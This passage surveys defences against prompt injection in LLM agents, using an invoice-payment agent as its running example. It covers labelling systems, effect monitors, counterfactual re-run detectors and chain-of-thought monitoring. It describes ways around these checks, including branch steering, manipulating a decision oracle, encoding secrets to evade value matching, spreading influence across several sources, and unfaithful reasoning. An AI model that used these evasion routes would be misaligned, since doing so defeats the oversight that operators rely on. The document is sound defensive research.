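Costa and colleagues tested something very similar by adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. Without any attacks, the checks cut the agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 75.0% to 37.0% on office tasks. The rate for travel tasks did not fall, but only because the policy let the agent use many travel tools after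 reading untrusted content, provided no confidential data got out.

A company could reduce this burden by using one model to read suppliers' messages and another to make payments, with neither able to do the other's job. The difficulty is deciding what the first model may pass to the second.

### CaMeL and FIDES

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an arrangement of this kind that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and ordinary software stores its answers in named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables to tools but never reads their contents, which the software fills in when the call takes place.

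CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads anything untrusted. According to Zhou and Zhang, an interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others and checks policies at each tool call. A program for the invoice agent might look like this:

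```
record  = warehouse.find_delivery(4471)
invoice = read_invoice(4471)
if record.confirmed:
    total = quarantined_model("find the total", invoice)
    pay(registered_supplier, total)
```

In run B, the warehouse has no record, so the program ends without paying. The supplier's email is not an input to the program and cannot add a step to it. The invoice still affects the total, and text hidden in it could make the quarantined model return $9,900 instead of $9,400. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient.

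A program fixed in advance works well for processing invoices because the company already knows the steps. It works much less well for research or troubleshooting, where the agent learns what to do next from what it reads.

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. When a tool returns data that would change the context from trusted (T) to untrusted (U), FIDES hides that data in a variable and leaves the rest visible. The planner can query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. For example, a user asks the agent to look for meeting requests in the latest emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner queries whether there is a request and allows only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar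 tool.

FIDES records the form of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer from an email gets the label (U, bool), and free text gets (U, string). A policy can then base endorsement on how much information an answer can carry. It can let a yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action but prevent free text from doing so, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a single bit.

With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, excluding three that the benchmark scored as successes but Costa and colleagues discounted. It completed 59.0% of office tasks, 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, well above the rates for an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks. It did worse on travel tasks, at 41.0%, partly because GPT-4o handled variables badly. Using the reasoning model o1 instead raised the travel figure to 68%.

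The perfect security score is partly due to how the team assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. The tests also left out the restricted answers, so they don't show how safe that form of endorsement is. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is worryingly similar to paying an invoice.

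### Kairos

CaMeL and FIDES both replace part of the agent, whereas *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that the operator cannot modify or inspect. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request must pass through the monitor on its way out, whether it came from a tool call or a script the agent wrote.

Kairos keeps a list of the values that the agent has received from trusted sources, starting with those in the user's task, instead of carrying labels through the model. When the agent attempts an action, the monitor checks whether the values that determine its effect, such as a recipient or a command, match entries on the list, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. The body of an email does not have to match, because users often want a summary of untrusted text.

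The operator writes a policy that declares the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it. If a rule forbids an effect, the monitor refuses it. If the values that determined the effect are trusted and the data may go to that destination, the monitor releases the effect. It defers all other effects, holding them while the agent carries on. File changes go into a copy that only the agent can read, and some network requests wait while the agent works with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the monitor must decide immediately.

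Hempel and colleagues use an example to show why waiting helps. A coding agent follows an online guide and installs a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many honest guides recommend hooks, so the policy cannot determine whether to accept this one. Kairos holds the change, and the agent's next commit runs the hook, which tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks this, and the attempt is good evidence for discarding the hook.

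A "decision oracle" decides the deferred cases. It can be a person, but in the tests it was a separate language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the agent's actions so far, the origin of each value and the untrusted content. It can release only what the policy deferred, and the monitor counts an unreadable answer as a refusal.

Kairos guarantees that every effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside can observe a refused effect. These guarantees hold even if the agent is completely hostile, but they assume that the agent has no route to the outside that bypasses the monitor, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model's supplier is not colluding with the attacker. Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects, which depends on the oracle's judgement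 and on the agent not disguising values. For example, an agent could get past the matching by encoding a private key before sending it.

In AgentDojo, Kairos cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects and deferred the rest to the oracle. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every deferred effect instead of sending it to the oracle, security stayed about the same, but the share of tasks completed fell by about half, from 85.1% to 42.7%.

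In AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo, an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the defended agent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended one. The defence increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack, and added about two milliseconds to each file operation. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. Because the benchmarks only simulate tools, an adapter supplied the monitor with tool names and arguments that it would not receive at a real boundary.

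Kairos would probably let run B through. The payee comes from the trusted supplier register, so if the policy checks only the payee, the monitor releases the payment without consulting the oracle. Hempel and colleagues exclude attacks that merely influence a decision from their threat model, and acknowledge that designs that carry labels through the planner can detect them. If the policy also checks the amount, which comes from the supplier's invoice, the monitor defers the payment. The oracle then has the delivery condition, the warehouse's empty answer and the supplier's email, and could well refuse the payment.

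### APEX

*APEX* (2026) describes a system that works out what the user has authorised before the agent reads anything untrusted. Its trusted inputs are the user's task, its own software and a register of the available tools. A language model uses these to compile a contract that lists the permitted effects and how the agent may arrive at each argument. Unlike a CaMeL program, the contract does not prescribe the order of steps.

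A contract has four kinds of clause. For the invoice agent, "acquire" clauses would fetch the invoice and the warehouse's records, and a "derive" clause would take the total from the invoice. A "conditional" clause could count the matching delivery records and pass on the total only if there is at least one. An "effect" clause would permit payment of that total to the registered supplier.

APEX keeps a receipt of every tool call and its result. When the agent proposes a payment, a component called WRAP works backwards through the contract to find the clauses the payment depends on, then recomputes the values from the receipts. The proposed payment must match the recomputed values exactly. Run B has no delivery records to count, so the contract never produces an amount, and WRAP rejects the payment.

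Sometimes several values fit a clause, as when an invoice shows a subtotal and a total. A language model then chooses one, but only from candidates that ordinary code has found in the permitted sources. If WRAP rejects a proposal, APEX tries to repair the proposal using values it has already established. If that fails, APEX either hands the remaining work to a new agent that has not read the earlier conversation, or stops. The contract stays the same throughout.

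A second component, PLANT, replaces pieces of untrusted text that the task does not need with random tokens that an attacker cannot predict. If a token turns up in a proposed action, the agent must have used information to which the contract gave no role. PLANT makes a replacement only where it can establish that this will not disturb the task, and it declined to make one in 32,043 of 38,518 placement decisions.

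The paper proves that every effect APEX lets through is one the user authorised, on three assumptions:

- The contract permits only what the user authorised.
- The receipts are accurate and the code runs correctly.
- The language model chooses correctly when several values fit.

Every effect must also pass through APEX, and recovery must preserve the contract and the history. The theorem depends most on the assumption about the contract. If the compiler omits the delivery condition, the contract permits run B and the theorem does not rule it out. FAVA has the same weakness.

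APEX reduced the attack success rate to 0% on five benchmarks and to 0.56%, or one case in 180, on the sixth. Attacks adapted to the defence also had a 0% success rate on the three sets of cases on which they were tested. Without APEX's WRAP component, 57.6% of attacks succeeded on a benchmark that adds malicious tools, and without its PLANT component, 6.45% succeeded on one with poisoned tool descriptions. Replacing the defence's own model with GLM-5.2 let a few more attacks through and lowered the share of tasks completed under attack. On one benchmark, APEX used about as many tokens as a simple method of marking untrusted text, but on two others it needed more inference than most rival defences.

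### Comparing the measurements

The Kairos and APEX teams each tested CaMeL alongside their own system, using the same kind of AgentDojo attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Agent model | Defence | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 |
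| GPT-4.1 | Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 17.0 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CaMeL | 1.1 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | APEX | 0.0 | 86.6 |

CaMeL completed twice as many tasks in the APEX team's test as in the Kairos team's. The newer model may be better at writing programs, or the two teams may have set CaMeL up differently. Either way, the table cannot show whether Kairos or APEX is better, and each team had an interest in its own system doing well. The table does suggest that a defence no longer has to halve the agent's usefulness, at least on AgentDojo.

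The attacks in these tests inject instructions that usually direct the agent to a new recipient, link or action. Hempel and colleagues attribute much of their security to this, because a new recipient will not match any trusted value. A low attack success score is therefore weak evidence about run B, where the supplier gives no instructions and the payee is correct.

### Choosing among permitted branches

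The CaMeL program above has only one route to a payment. Suppose the warehouse system is often down, so the privileged model adds a fallback. If there is no delivery record, the quarantined model checks whether an email confirms the delivery, and the program pays if one does. The privileged model wrote this program before reading anything untrusted, and no email can add a step to it. But when the record is missing, a supplier can now make the payment branch run by sending an email that confirms the delivery.

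*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it takes belongs to the plan approved in advance. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot influence which approved branch runs or set the security-critical details of an action. An ordinary prompt injection breaks control-flow integrity by adding an action, whereas branch steering breaks data-flow integrity while leaving the plan intact. The supplier's email would do the latter in the program with the fallback.

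The problem grows with the number of branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A plan for such an agent has to allow for pop-ups, missing buttons and changed layouts, so it needs about ten times as many tool calls and branches as a plan for an AgentDojo task. Roughly half of its steps are fallbacks that do not run in a given execution. An attacker who draws a fake button on a web page can send the agent down a dangerous branch that the plan permits.

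*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot inspect the plan. That seems reasonable for a one-off request. But an invoice agent runs much the same plan every week, and a supplier who notices that payments still arrive when the warehouse system is down could probably guess that the agent accepts emails.

The obvious fix is to label the branch as well as the data. If an untrusted email decides whether a branch runs, every action inside the branch becomes untrusted, and the fallback payment fails the test. This moves the system towards noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for practical agents. Their formal guarantee covers direct data flows, but not information revealed by the choice of steps. A company that labelled branches would also block harmless ones, such as a rule that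 puts large invoices in a separate batch, and would have to endorse each exception individually.

### Endorsement granted too freely

A careless endorsement can undo the tracking. FIDES can endorse an answer because it is short, and limiting length is a sensible precaution against injected instructions. Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer may still decide something important. In their example, a workflow accepts only a yes or no from a source on whether a draft is approved for external release. The format limits what the answer can contain, but it does not give the source authority to approve the release. Run B has the same problem, because the supplier needs only a "yes" to "was the delivery confirmed?"

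Endorsing a particular source for a particular question is safer. The company could accept emails about deliveries from the warehouse's own address, which mail servers can authenticate, and continue to distrust its emails about prices. This can still fail if a warehouse clerk forwards the supplier's email without comment. The address is genuine but the claim is the supplier's, so the software would have to label the forwarded text separately.

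In Kairos, the oracle decides what to endorse, and an attacker can try to manipulate it through the content it has to read. The adaptive attacks that succeeded exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to act on a document, and the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's. APEX avoids this problem by not fully supporting such tasks. It cannot turn a request to follow an email's instructions into a complete contract in advance, because those instructions are not yet known.

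Kairos limits the damage from a bad endorsement by applying each endorsement to only one effect. If the agent uses the same untrusted value again, the monitor defers that effect too. This caution interrupts long tasks. In tests under attack, open-ended tasks that continued past one deferred effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting an endorsement cover later effects with the same origin and destination. For an invoice agent, one mistaken approval could let a supplier confirm its own deliveries from then on.

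### A known origin and a false record

A correct record of where information came from does not make the information true. If a pallet is wrongly scanned, its record still comes from the warehouse system. *APEX* notes that its receipts likewise accurately record whatever a tool returned, including malicious content. Conversely, the supplier's email in run B may be true, and blocking the payment would then delay money the company owes. That delay is still what the company asked for, and it ends when somebody in the warehouse records the delivery.

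Some false records are labelling mistakes. Suppose suppliers can upload delivery notices through a website, and the warehouse system stores them beside the clerks' own scans. A single label for the whole system would make a supplier's claim look like the warehouse's confirmation. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. Combining two pieces of data merges their lists. The label on an uploaded notice would list the supplier, so the company could refuse to count the notice as confirmation.

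Labels don't help if the supplier bribes a clerk to scan an empty pallet, because the clerk is entitled to make the record. Clark and Wilson proposed dividing the work among several people, so that fraud requires more than one of them, and periodically checking the records against the real world. In this case, a stock count would reveal the missing goods.

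## Re-running a decision without the untrusted content

Source labels record that the supplier's email was in the agent's context, and a counterfactual test can show whether it made any difference. For the invoice agent, it has four steps:

1. Save everything in the agent's context just before it requested the payment.
2. Make a copy with the same task and the same other inputs, but without the email.
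3. Run the model on the copy, without carrying out any tool call it requests.
4. Compare the action it chooses with the original one.

If the agent no longer requests the payment when re-run without the email, the email probably influenced the original decision. This test is a practical version of the comparison behind noninterference, but it can't establish influence with certainty because the model's choices vary between runs.

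### Eighteen payments in twenty

Suppose the company repeats run B's decision 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. The agent pays 18 times with the email and 3 times without it.

difference = 18/20 − 3/20 = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75

standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 55 to 95 percentage points. This formula is rough for such small samples. Newcombe's method, which handles them better, gives 46 to 87 points. By either calculation, the email clearly has a large effect.

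The three payments made without the email are a separate problem, because the agent had neither a warehouse record nor the supplier's assurance when it made them. If the email never discourages a payment, about five in six of the payments made with it (0.75 ÷ 0.90) would not have happened without it, though nobody can tell which ones.

A monitor that re-runs each payment only once has much weaker evidence. If the agent's true payment rate without the email is 15%, it will still pay in 15% of re-runs, and the monitor will wrongly clear the email in those cases. The monitor can also wrongly blame an email that has no effect. If the agent pays in 70% of runs with or without the email, 30% of re-runs will end without a payment, making the email look responsible.

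Developers can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. But the model will then pay every time, whether it favours paying slightly or strongly. If it favours paying only slightly, a trivial change to the prompt could reverse the decision, so a changed action is still weak evidence about the email's content.

### MELON

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early defence of this kind, removes the user's task and keeps the outside content. It runs the agent normally and also does a masked run, which gives the model the same tool results but replaces the user's task with a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the normal run proposes a tool call similar to one from the masked run, MELON stops the agent.

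Similar tool calls in the two runs are suspicious because the masked run has no information about what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. In the masked run, the agent requests the transfer because the email is the only remaining source of specific instructions. If the agent requests the same transfer in the normal run, the email probably caused it. A legitimate tool call depends on the user's task, so it should not appear when that task is masked.

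The masked run often reaches the injected task before the normal run does, because it has no other task to complete. MELON therefore stores the masked run's tool calls and compares each later call in the normal run with all of them.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but it also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 80.41% to 68.04% and roughly doubled the API cost. It raised nine false alarms, a rate of 9.28%, all on tasks where the user told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, which is reasonable if strangers can edit the page but too strict if the user wrote the list.

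The paper also gives a formal guarantee, based on averaging over many masked runs with different neutral requests. By its formula, the error rate is below 0.1% for 100 masks under favourable assumptions, including that the masks err independently. In the main experiments, MELON used one mask.

MELON would probably miss run B. The supplier's email contains no instruction, so nothing would prompt the agent to request a payment in the masked run, and MELON would have no matching request to detect.

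### Three methods from 2026

Newer methods change the outside content while keeping the user's task. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites everything the agent's tools returned so that it is less likely to steer the agent. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." If the model proposes an equivalent tool call after reading the rewritten version, the original call goes ahead.

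They rewrite the content because the agent needs the facts in it. Deleting an invoice would change the payment whether or not the invoice contained an attack. They also keep the agent's past actions identical in both runs, since small differences in planning would otherwise accumulate and look like effects of the content.

No standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard, but it used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks optimised against the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences. He et al. excluded tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine an action, the kind of task on which MELON raised its false alarms.

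Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence without generating new actions. When the agent proposes a consequential action, a smaller model calculates how likely that exact action is with the full context. It repeats the calculation without the user's request, then without each tool result in turn. The influence of an input X on an action Y is:

influence = log P(Y with X) − log P(Y without X)

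CausalArmor divides this by the length of the action, so that longer actions do not get larger scores. If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, another model removes any instructions from the tool result and the agent decides again.

Using probabilities avoids the problem of single re-runs, because a drop from 90% to 15% is directly visible. But the probabilities come from the smaller model, which may not respond to an email the way the agent does. In tests with different small models, those above 12 billion parameters stopped nearly every attack.

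CausalArmor could still miss run B. Suppose the probability of payment is 90% with the full context, 15% without the email and 1% without the user's request. Before the adjustment for length, the email's influence is log(0.90 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.8 and the request's is log(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.5. The request has more influence because an agent would rarely pay an invoice without being asked, so CausalArmor lets the payment through.

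On AgentDojo, CausalArmor kept attack success below 1% for all three models and made ordinary runs take 22% to 30% longer. The two stronger models completed fewer ordinary tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 89.44% to 82.47% and Gemini 3 Pro from 92.78% to 86.60%.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four dry runs after each tool result. It first identifies suspicious passages by replacing the user's request with a question about whether the content is trying to control the agent. It then cuts those passages, restores the user's request and tests whether the agent still proposes the same action. It normally raises an alarm only if the cut removes both this action and the one the passages called for. It also looks for trends across three successive tool results, since an injection may take effect only later.

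After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned content. In one test under attack, it completed 92.32% of tasks this way, compared with 55.36% when an alarm ended the run.

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models, so the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.39% per model. It intervened in two, four or five of 97 ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With Qwen3-Max, ordinary runs took 2.22 times as long and used 2.51 times as many tokens. In a smaller study on OpenClaw, it raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and 2 of 60 ordinary ones. It did worse on longer workflows, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and it intervened in 9 of 96 ordinary runs.

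### A rival team's measurements

Zhang and colleagues also tested the other three methods. The table gives their results for GPT-4o as percentages, with attack success averaged over three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Attacks succeeding | Ordinary runs with an intervention | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.17 | 0.00 | 78.35 |
| MELON | 0.95 | 23.71 | 56.70 |
| CausalArmor | 12.23 | 57.73 | 71.13 |
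| AttriGuard | 4.15 | 25.77 | 73.20 |
| AgentSentry | 0.00 | 2.06 | 76.29 |

CausalArmor let through far more attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. Some of the gap could come from the different models and attacks, and Zhang and colleagues had an interest in AgentSentry performing best. MELON's false alarm rate also more than doubled, although both teams used GPT-4o. Until independent researchers repeat the tests, a company should expect these defences to perform worse on its own agent than in the original papers.

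Interventions differ in how much harm they do. CausalArmor intervened in more than half of ordinary runs, but it only cleaned the text, and the agent still completed most of the tasks. MELON stopped the agent, so each false alarm was more likely to leave the user without a result.

Every attack in these figures tries to make the agent do something the user never requested. Two attacks that got past AgentSentry in a separate test were more like run B, because the outside content in both gave a false recipient as ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine whether a plausible value is true.

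AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, deliberately allows some of this influence. In their example, a user tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The user has made the choice between Alice and Bob depend on the page, so AttriGuard only aims to stop the page from causing anything else, such as adding Carol. In run B, AttriGuard would rewrite the supplier's email as a report of what the text states, and the agent would probably still pay.

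### Dependence and error

Deleting the email would reveal its influence in run B, but the same test would flag the sound payment in run A, because the agent depends on the warehouse record, as the company told it to. If the agent pays in 19 of 20 runs with the record and 1 of 20 without it, the difference is 90 percentage points, larger than the email's 75.

A decision's dependence on a source is therefore evidence of error only when combined with a rule about which sources may decide which questions. The company's rule is that only the warehouse system may decide whether goods arrived, so the decision should depend on the warehouse record, and any dependence on the email violates the rule.

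*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes that a decision should depend only on the task-relevant part of untrusted data. This would stop a fake award from influencing an agent looking for the lowest price. It would not clearly rule out the email in run B, because a statement about the delivery is highly relevant to the task. The company's rule therefore has to specify the source of the information as well as its subject.

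A test that only removes the email would miss the careless agent, which pays every invoice. A company can catch it with a second test on a payment backed by both a warehouse record and a supplier's email. The agent should still pay when the email is removed, but it should not pay when the record is removed and the email stays. A careful agent passes both parts, while the careless agent and the gullible one fail the second.

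Whether the email is true is a separate question from whether it influenced the agent. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) presents a framework for finding why scientific agents give wrong answers. The framework checks claims against the literature and the web before testing their influence, then replaces false claims with corrections and resumes the run from that point. The invoice company could similarly replace "the warehouse confirmed delivery" with "the warehouse has no record of delivery" and see whether the agent still pays. This is more precise than deleting the whole email, which might also remove an invoice number the agent needs.

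### Several sources that each suffice

Removing one source at a time fails to detect influence when either of two sources would be enough to cause the action. If the supplier makes the same false statement in two emails, the agent still pays when either email is removed. Each email therefore appears to have no influence, although removing both would stop the payment.

Testing every combination of sources quickly becomes impractical. Ten sources have 1,023 possible groups to remove, and testing each group 20 times would take 20,460 runs. Removing all the content that should not decide the question at once takes far fewer runs. For the invoice agent, that means removing every supplier's statement about the delivery in one re-run. This does not identify the email responsible, but the company can hold the payment first and investigate afterwards.

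Kim and colleagues recognise that an attacker could stay below CausalArmor's threshold by spreading influence over several sources. They consider this hard because an attack usually needs one decisive passage that tells the agent to act. That may be true of injected instructions, but a supplier can repeat a false claim simply by sending another email.

### Steps that a re-run cannot undo

The email may have influenced the agent's actions before the payment decision. Suppose the agent reads it and marks the invoice "approved" in the accounting system. If only the final decision is re-run without the email, the approval remains and the agent still pays. AttriGuard has this weakness because it keeps past actions fixed, although doing so otherwise makes its comparison more reliable.

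Untrusted content can also keep influencing an agent through the agent's own earlier reasoning, even after the content is removed. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to follow a landlord's notice. The notice contains a fake warning that the agent must transfer money to unlock the full text. The defence removed the warning, but the agent had already written that the transfer was necessary, and it sent the money. Replacing such reasoning with a placeholder cut CausalArmor's average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

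In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an injected message leads a customer-support agent to issue a full refund. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision from the previous step, so an investigator who wants to know where a failed run like this went wrong has to change an earlier step. Reading the transcript is a poor way to find the responsible step, since the best accuracy on the benchmark the paper cites is only about 14%. The paper's method instead changes a step and observes whether the outcome changes.

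*CausalFlow* (2026) points out that replacing a step means running every later step again. With a payment agent, those steps must use simulated tools, or the test could pay the supplier twice. Recorded answers help only while the new run makes the same queries. If the agent now contacts the warehouse by another route, there is no recorded answer. Contacting the real warehouse a week later may produce a different answer, because a clerk could have recorded the delivery since.

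### Testing live or before deployment

A live test can stop a payment steered by untrusted content, but it delays every ordinary payment and may flag some by mistake. If AgentSentry's 2.06% false-positive rate for GPT-4o applied to individual payments, it would intervene in about 206 of every 10,000 legitimate payments. That rate comes from only 97 tasks, so its confidence interval runs from about 25 to 725 interventions.

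Live tests also usually rely on very few re-runs. AgentSentry uses one deterministic outcome for each condition, and Zhang and colleagues attribute one of the seven missed attacks on OpenClaw to output that varied between runs. Running 20 trials with the email and 20 without it would give better evidence, but doing so for every invoice would be expensive. A company could run these trials only for large or unusual payments.

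Before deployment, developers can repeat each case hundreds of times with simulated payments. Smaller effects take this many runs to detect. If an email raises the payment rate from 15% to 25%, developers need about 250 runs with it and 250 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can also vary the email's wording and position, or put the same claim in an invoice. The results cover only the cases they thought to test, and the agent may behave differently with a new model or prompt.

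If these tests show that suppliers' emails affect the agent's beliefs about deliveries, the company can have the payment service check the delivery condition and skip live re-runs for that check. Live re-runs are more useful for decisions with no simple condition to check, such as the choice between two qualified suppliers. Removing one supplier's promotional message and repeating the choice could show that the message was decisive, even though the agent was allowed to pick either supplier.

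## Monitoring the agent's plan, reasoning and internal state

Re-running a decision is a way to infer what influenced an agent from the choices it makes. A monitor can also read what the agent writes before it acts. Many agents write a plan, and most current models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Whoever runs the model can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

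| Evidence | What the monitor receives | What it compares this with | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Written rules, or a second plan made from the user's request alone | Accept, reject, revise or ask a person |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning, usually with the task and other inputs | The task the principal set | A judgement about what the agent is doing and why |
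| Activations | Internal numbers from one moment in the run | Activations from before the outside content arrived, or patterns learned from earlier attacks | A score, with an alarm above some threshold |

### Checking a plan against rules

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's plan is a short program that software checks against formal rules before anything runs. In its example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. One rule requires a check called No-Flown before any cancellation. The plan looks up the reservation, tests its age, cabin class and insurance, and then cancels. No path through the program includes the No-Flown check, so Soteria rejects the plan.

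The invoice company could similarly require a warehouse query on every path that leads to a payment. This rule would reject a plan that paid every invoice without checking, but it would not catch run B, where the agent does query the warehouse. The agent also writes its plan before it opens the supplier's email, so the plan can be the same in both runs.

The rule therefore has to make payment depend on a delivery record, as the CaMeL program did. But a Soteria plan can also ask a language model a question and have software check at run time that the answer meets a condition. If the condition only requires a yes or no, the supplier's email can still lead the model to answer "yes", as it could with FIDES's short answers.

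### Comparing the agent with a second planner

*PlanGuard* (2026) replaces the formal rules with a second planner. This planner receives only the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, and lists the calls the task needs. When the agent proposes a call, PlanGuard checks whether it is on the list. If the parameters differ from the listed ones, a language model classifies the difference as harmless formatting or a change of intent.

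That model also reads the reasoning the agent wrote just before the call, which weakens the isolation. The agent may have written that reasoning after reading the supplier's email, so the email's claim can reach the judge in the agent's own words. The judge would also run often at the invoice company, because a planner that hasn't read an invoice can't list the amount to pay.

*VIGIL* (2026) likewise derives a sketch of the task from the user's request alone. Each step in the sketch may contain only one action, one constraint or one piece of information to retrieve. This should help with run B, because the delivery condition gets its own step and is less likely to be overlooked than it would be within a broader step such as "process the invoice".

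The planner in *SIEVE* (2025) has to name the source of each parameter as the user, an earlier step or a fixed value. If the company treated "delivery confirmed" as a parameter, the plan could tie it to the warehouse query and exclude the email. But SIEVE also calls for fallback steps wherever an important call might fail, and these could bring back the fallback to suppliers' emails described earlier.

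Plan review works only if the agent keeps to the plan. Forrester describes products that intercept a plan and block it, send it to a person or narrow its scope, and notes that they depend on the plan staying stable afterwards. Agents bought from another company may not reveal a plan. Some platforms avoid the problem by writing the plan themselves and passing the agent one approved step at a time, but this removes much of the reason for buying the agent.

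Another option is to review each step as it comes up. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), before each tool call, the agent briefly explains why it needs the tool, and a guard model called Tri-Guard allows the call, refuses the task or sends back advice on revising the plan. For run B, the ideal advice would be to ask the warehouse. Guard models that weren't trained on complete runs tended to refuse partly unsafe plans outright. In run B, that would stop the payment without telling the agent how to settle the question.

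### What a chain of thought has to contain

A step-by-step guard reads the explanation the agent offers, while a chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning behind it. That reasoning may be more informative because the agent writes it to solve the problem. The main objection to chain-of-thought monitoring is that the written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the decision.

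*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to. A model has to write out intermediate steps if it can't solve a problem without doing so. On an easier problem, it may still write the steps because it tends to, or it may omit them. Run B is an easy problem because the agent only has to match one condition with one sentence in an email, so it doesn't need to write down which source it relied on.

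Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the right standard is monitorability rather than complete faithfulness. Reasoning text is monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour from it. An agent doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not fully faithful to its computation, but a monitor that knows the answer can still follow it. By this standard, the reasoning in run B only has to reveal that the agent accepted the supplier's word about the delivery.

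A readable and complete chain of thought can also support a bad decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored well on hard benchmarks. An agent that reasoned "The supplier's email confirms delivery, so the invoice is due" would presumably score well too, even if the email were false.

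### Monitors with and without the reasoning

OpenAI's main test suite, introduced in December 2025, measures how much an agent's reasoning helps a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the agent did on a task. Some questions are about the steps the agent took, such as whether it used a certain theorem, and others are about a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. In the intervention tests, researchers add something to the agent's input, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether the addition influenced the agent's answer. These tests are the most similar to run B, where the supplier's email is the hint.

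Guan and colleagues establish the correct answer by sampling each intervention problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and keeping only the problems where the hint raised the rate of the behaviour in question. By chance, about half of the hints with no real effect will appear to raise the rate. In one training run, this noise made monitorability appear to fall when the model had mostly stopped showing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. The team now uses 60% of the samples to select problems and the rest to score the monitor.

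The score, g-mean², is broadly the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors that all receive the agent's inputs. One also receives the chain of thought, another receives the actions and tool results, and the third receives everything. In this evaluation suite, the two monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that could not, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer.

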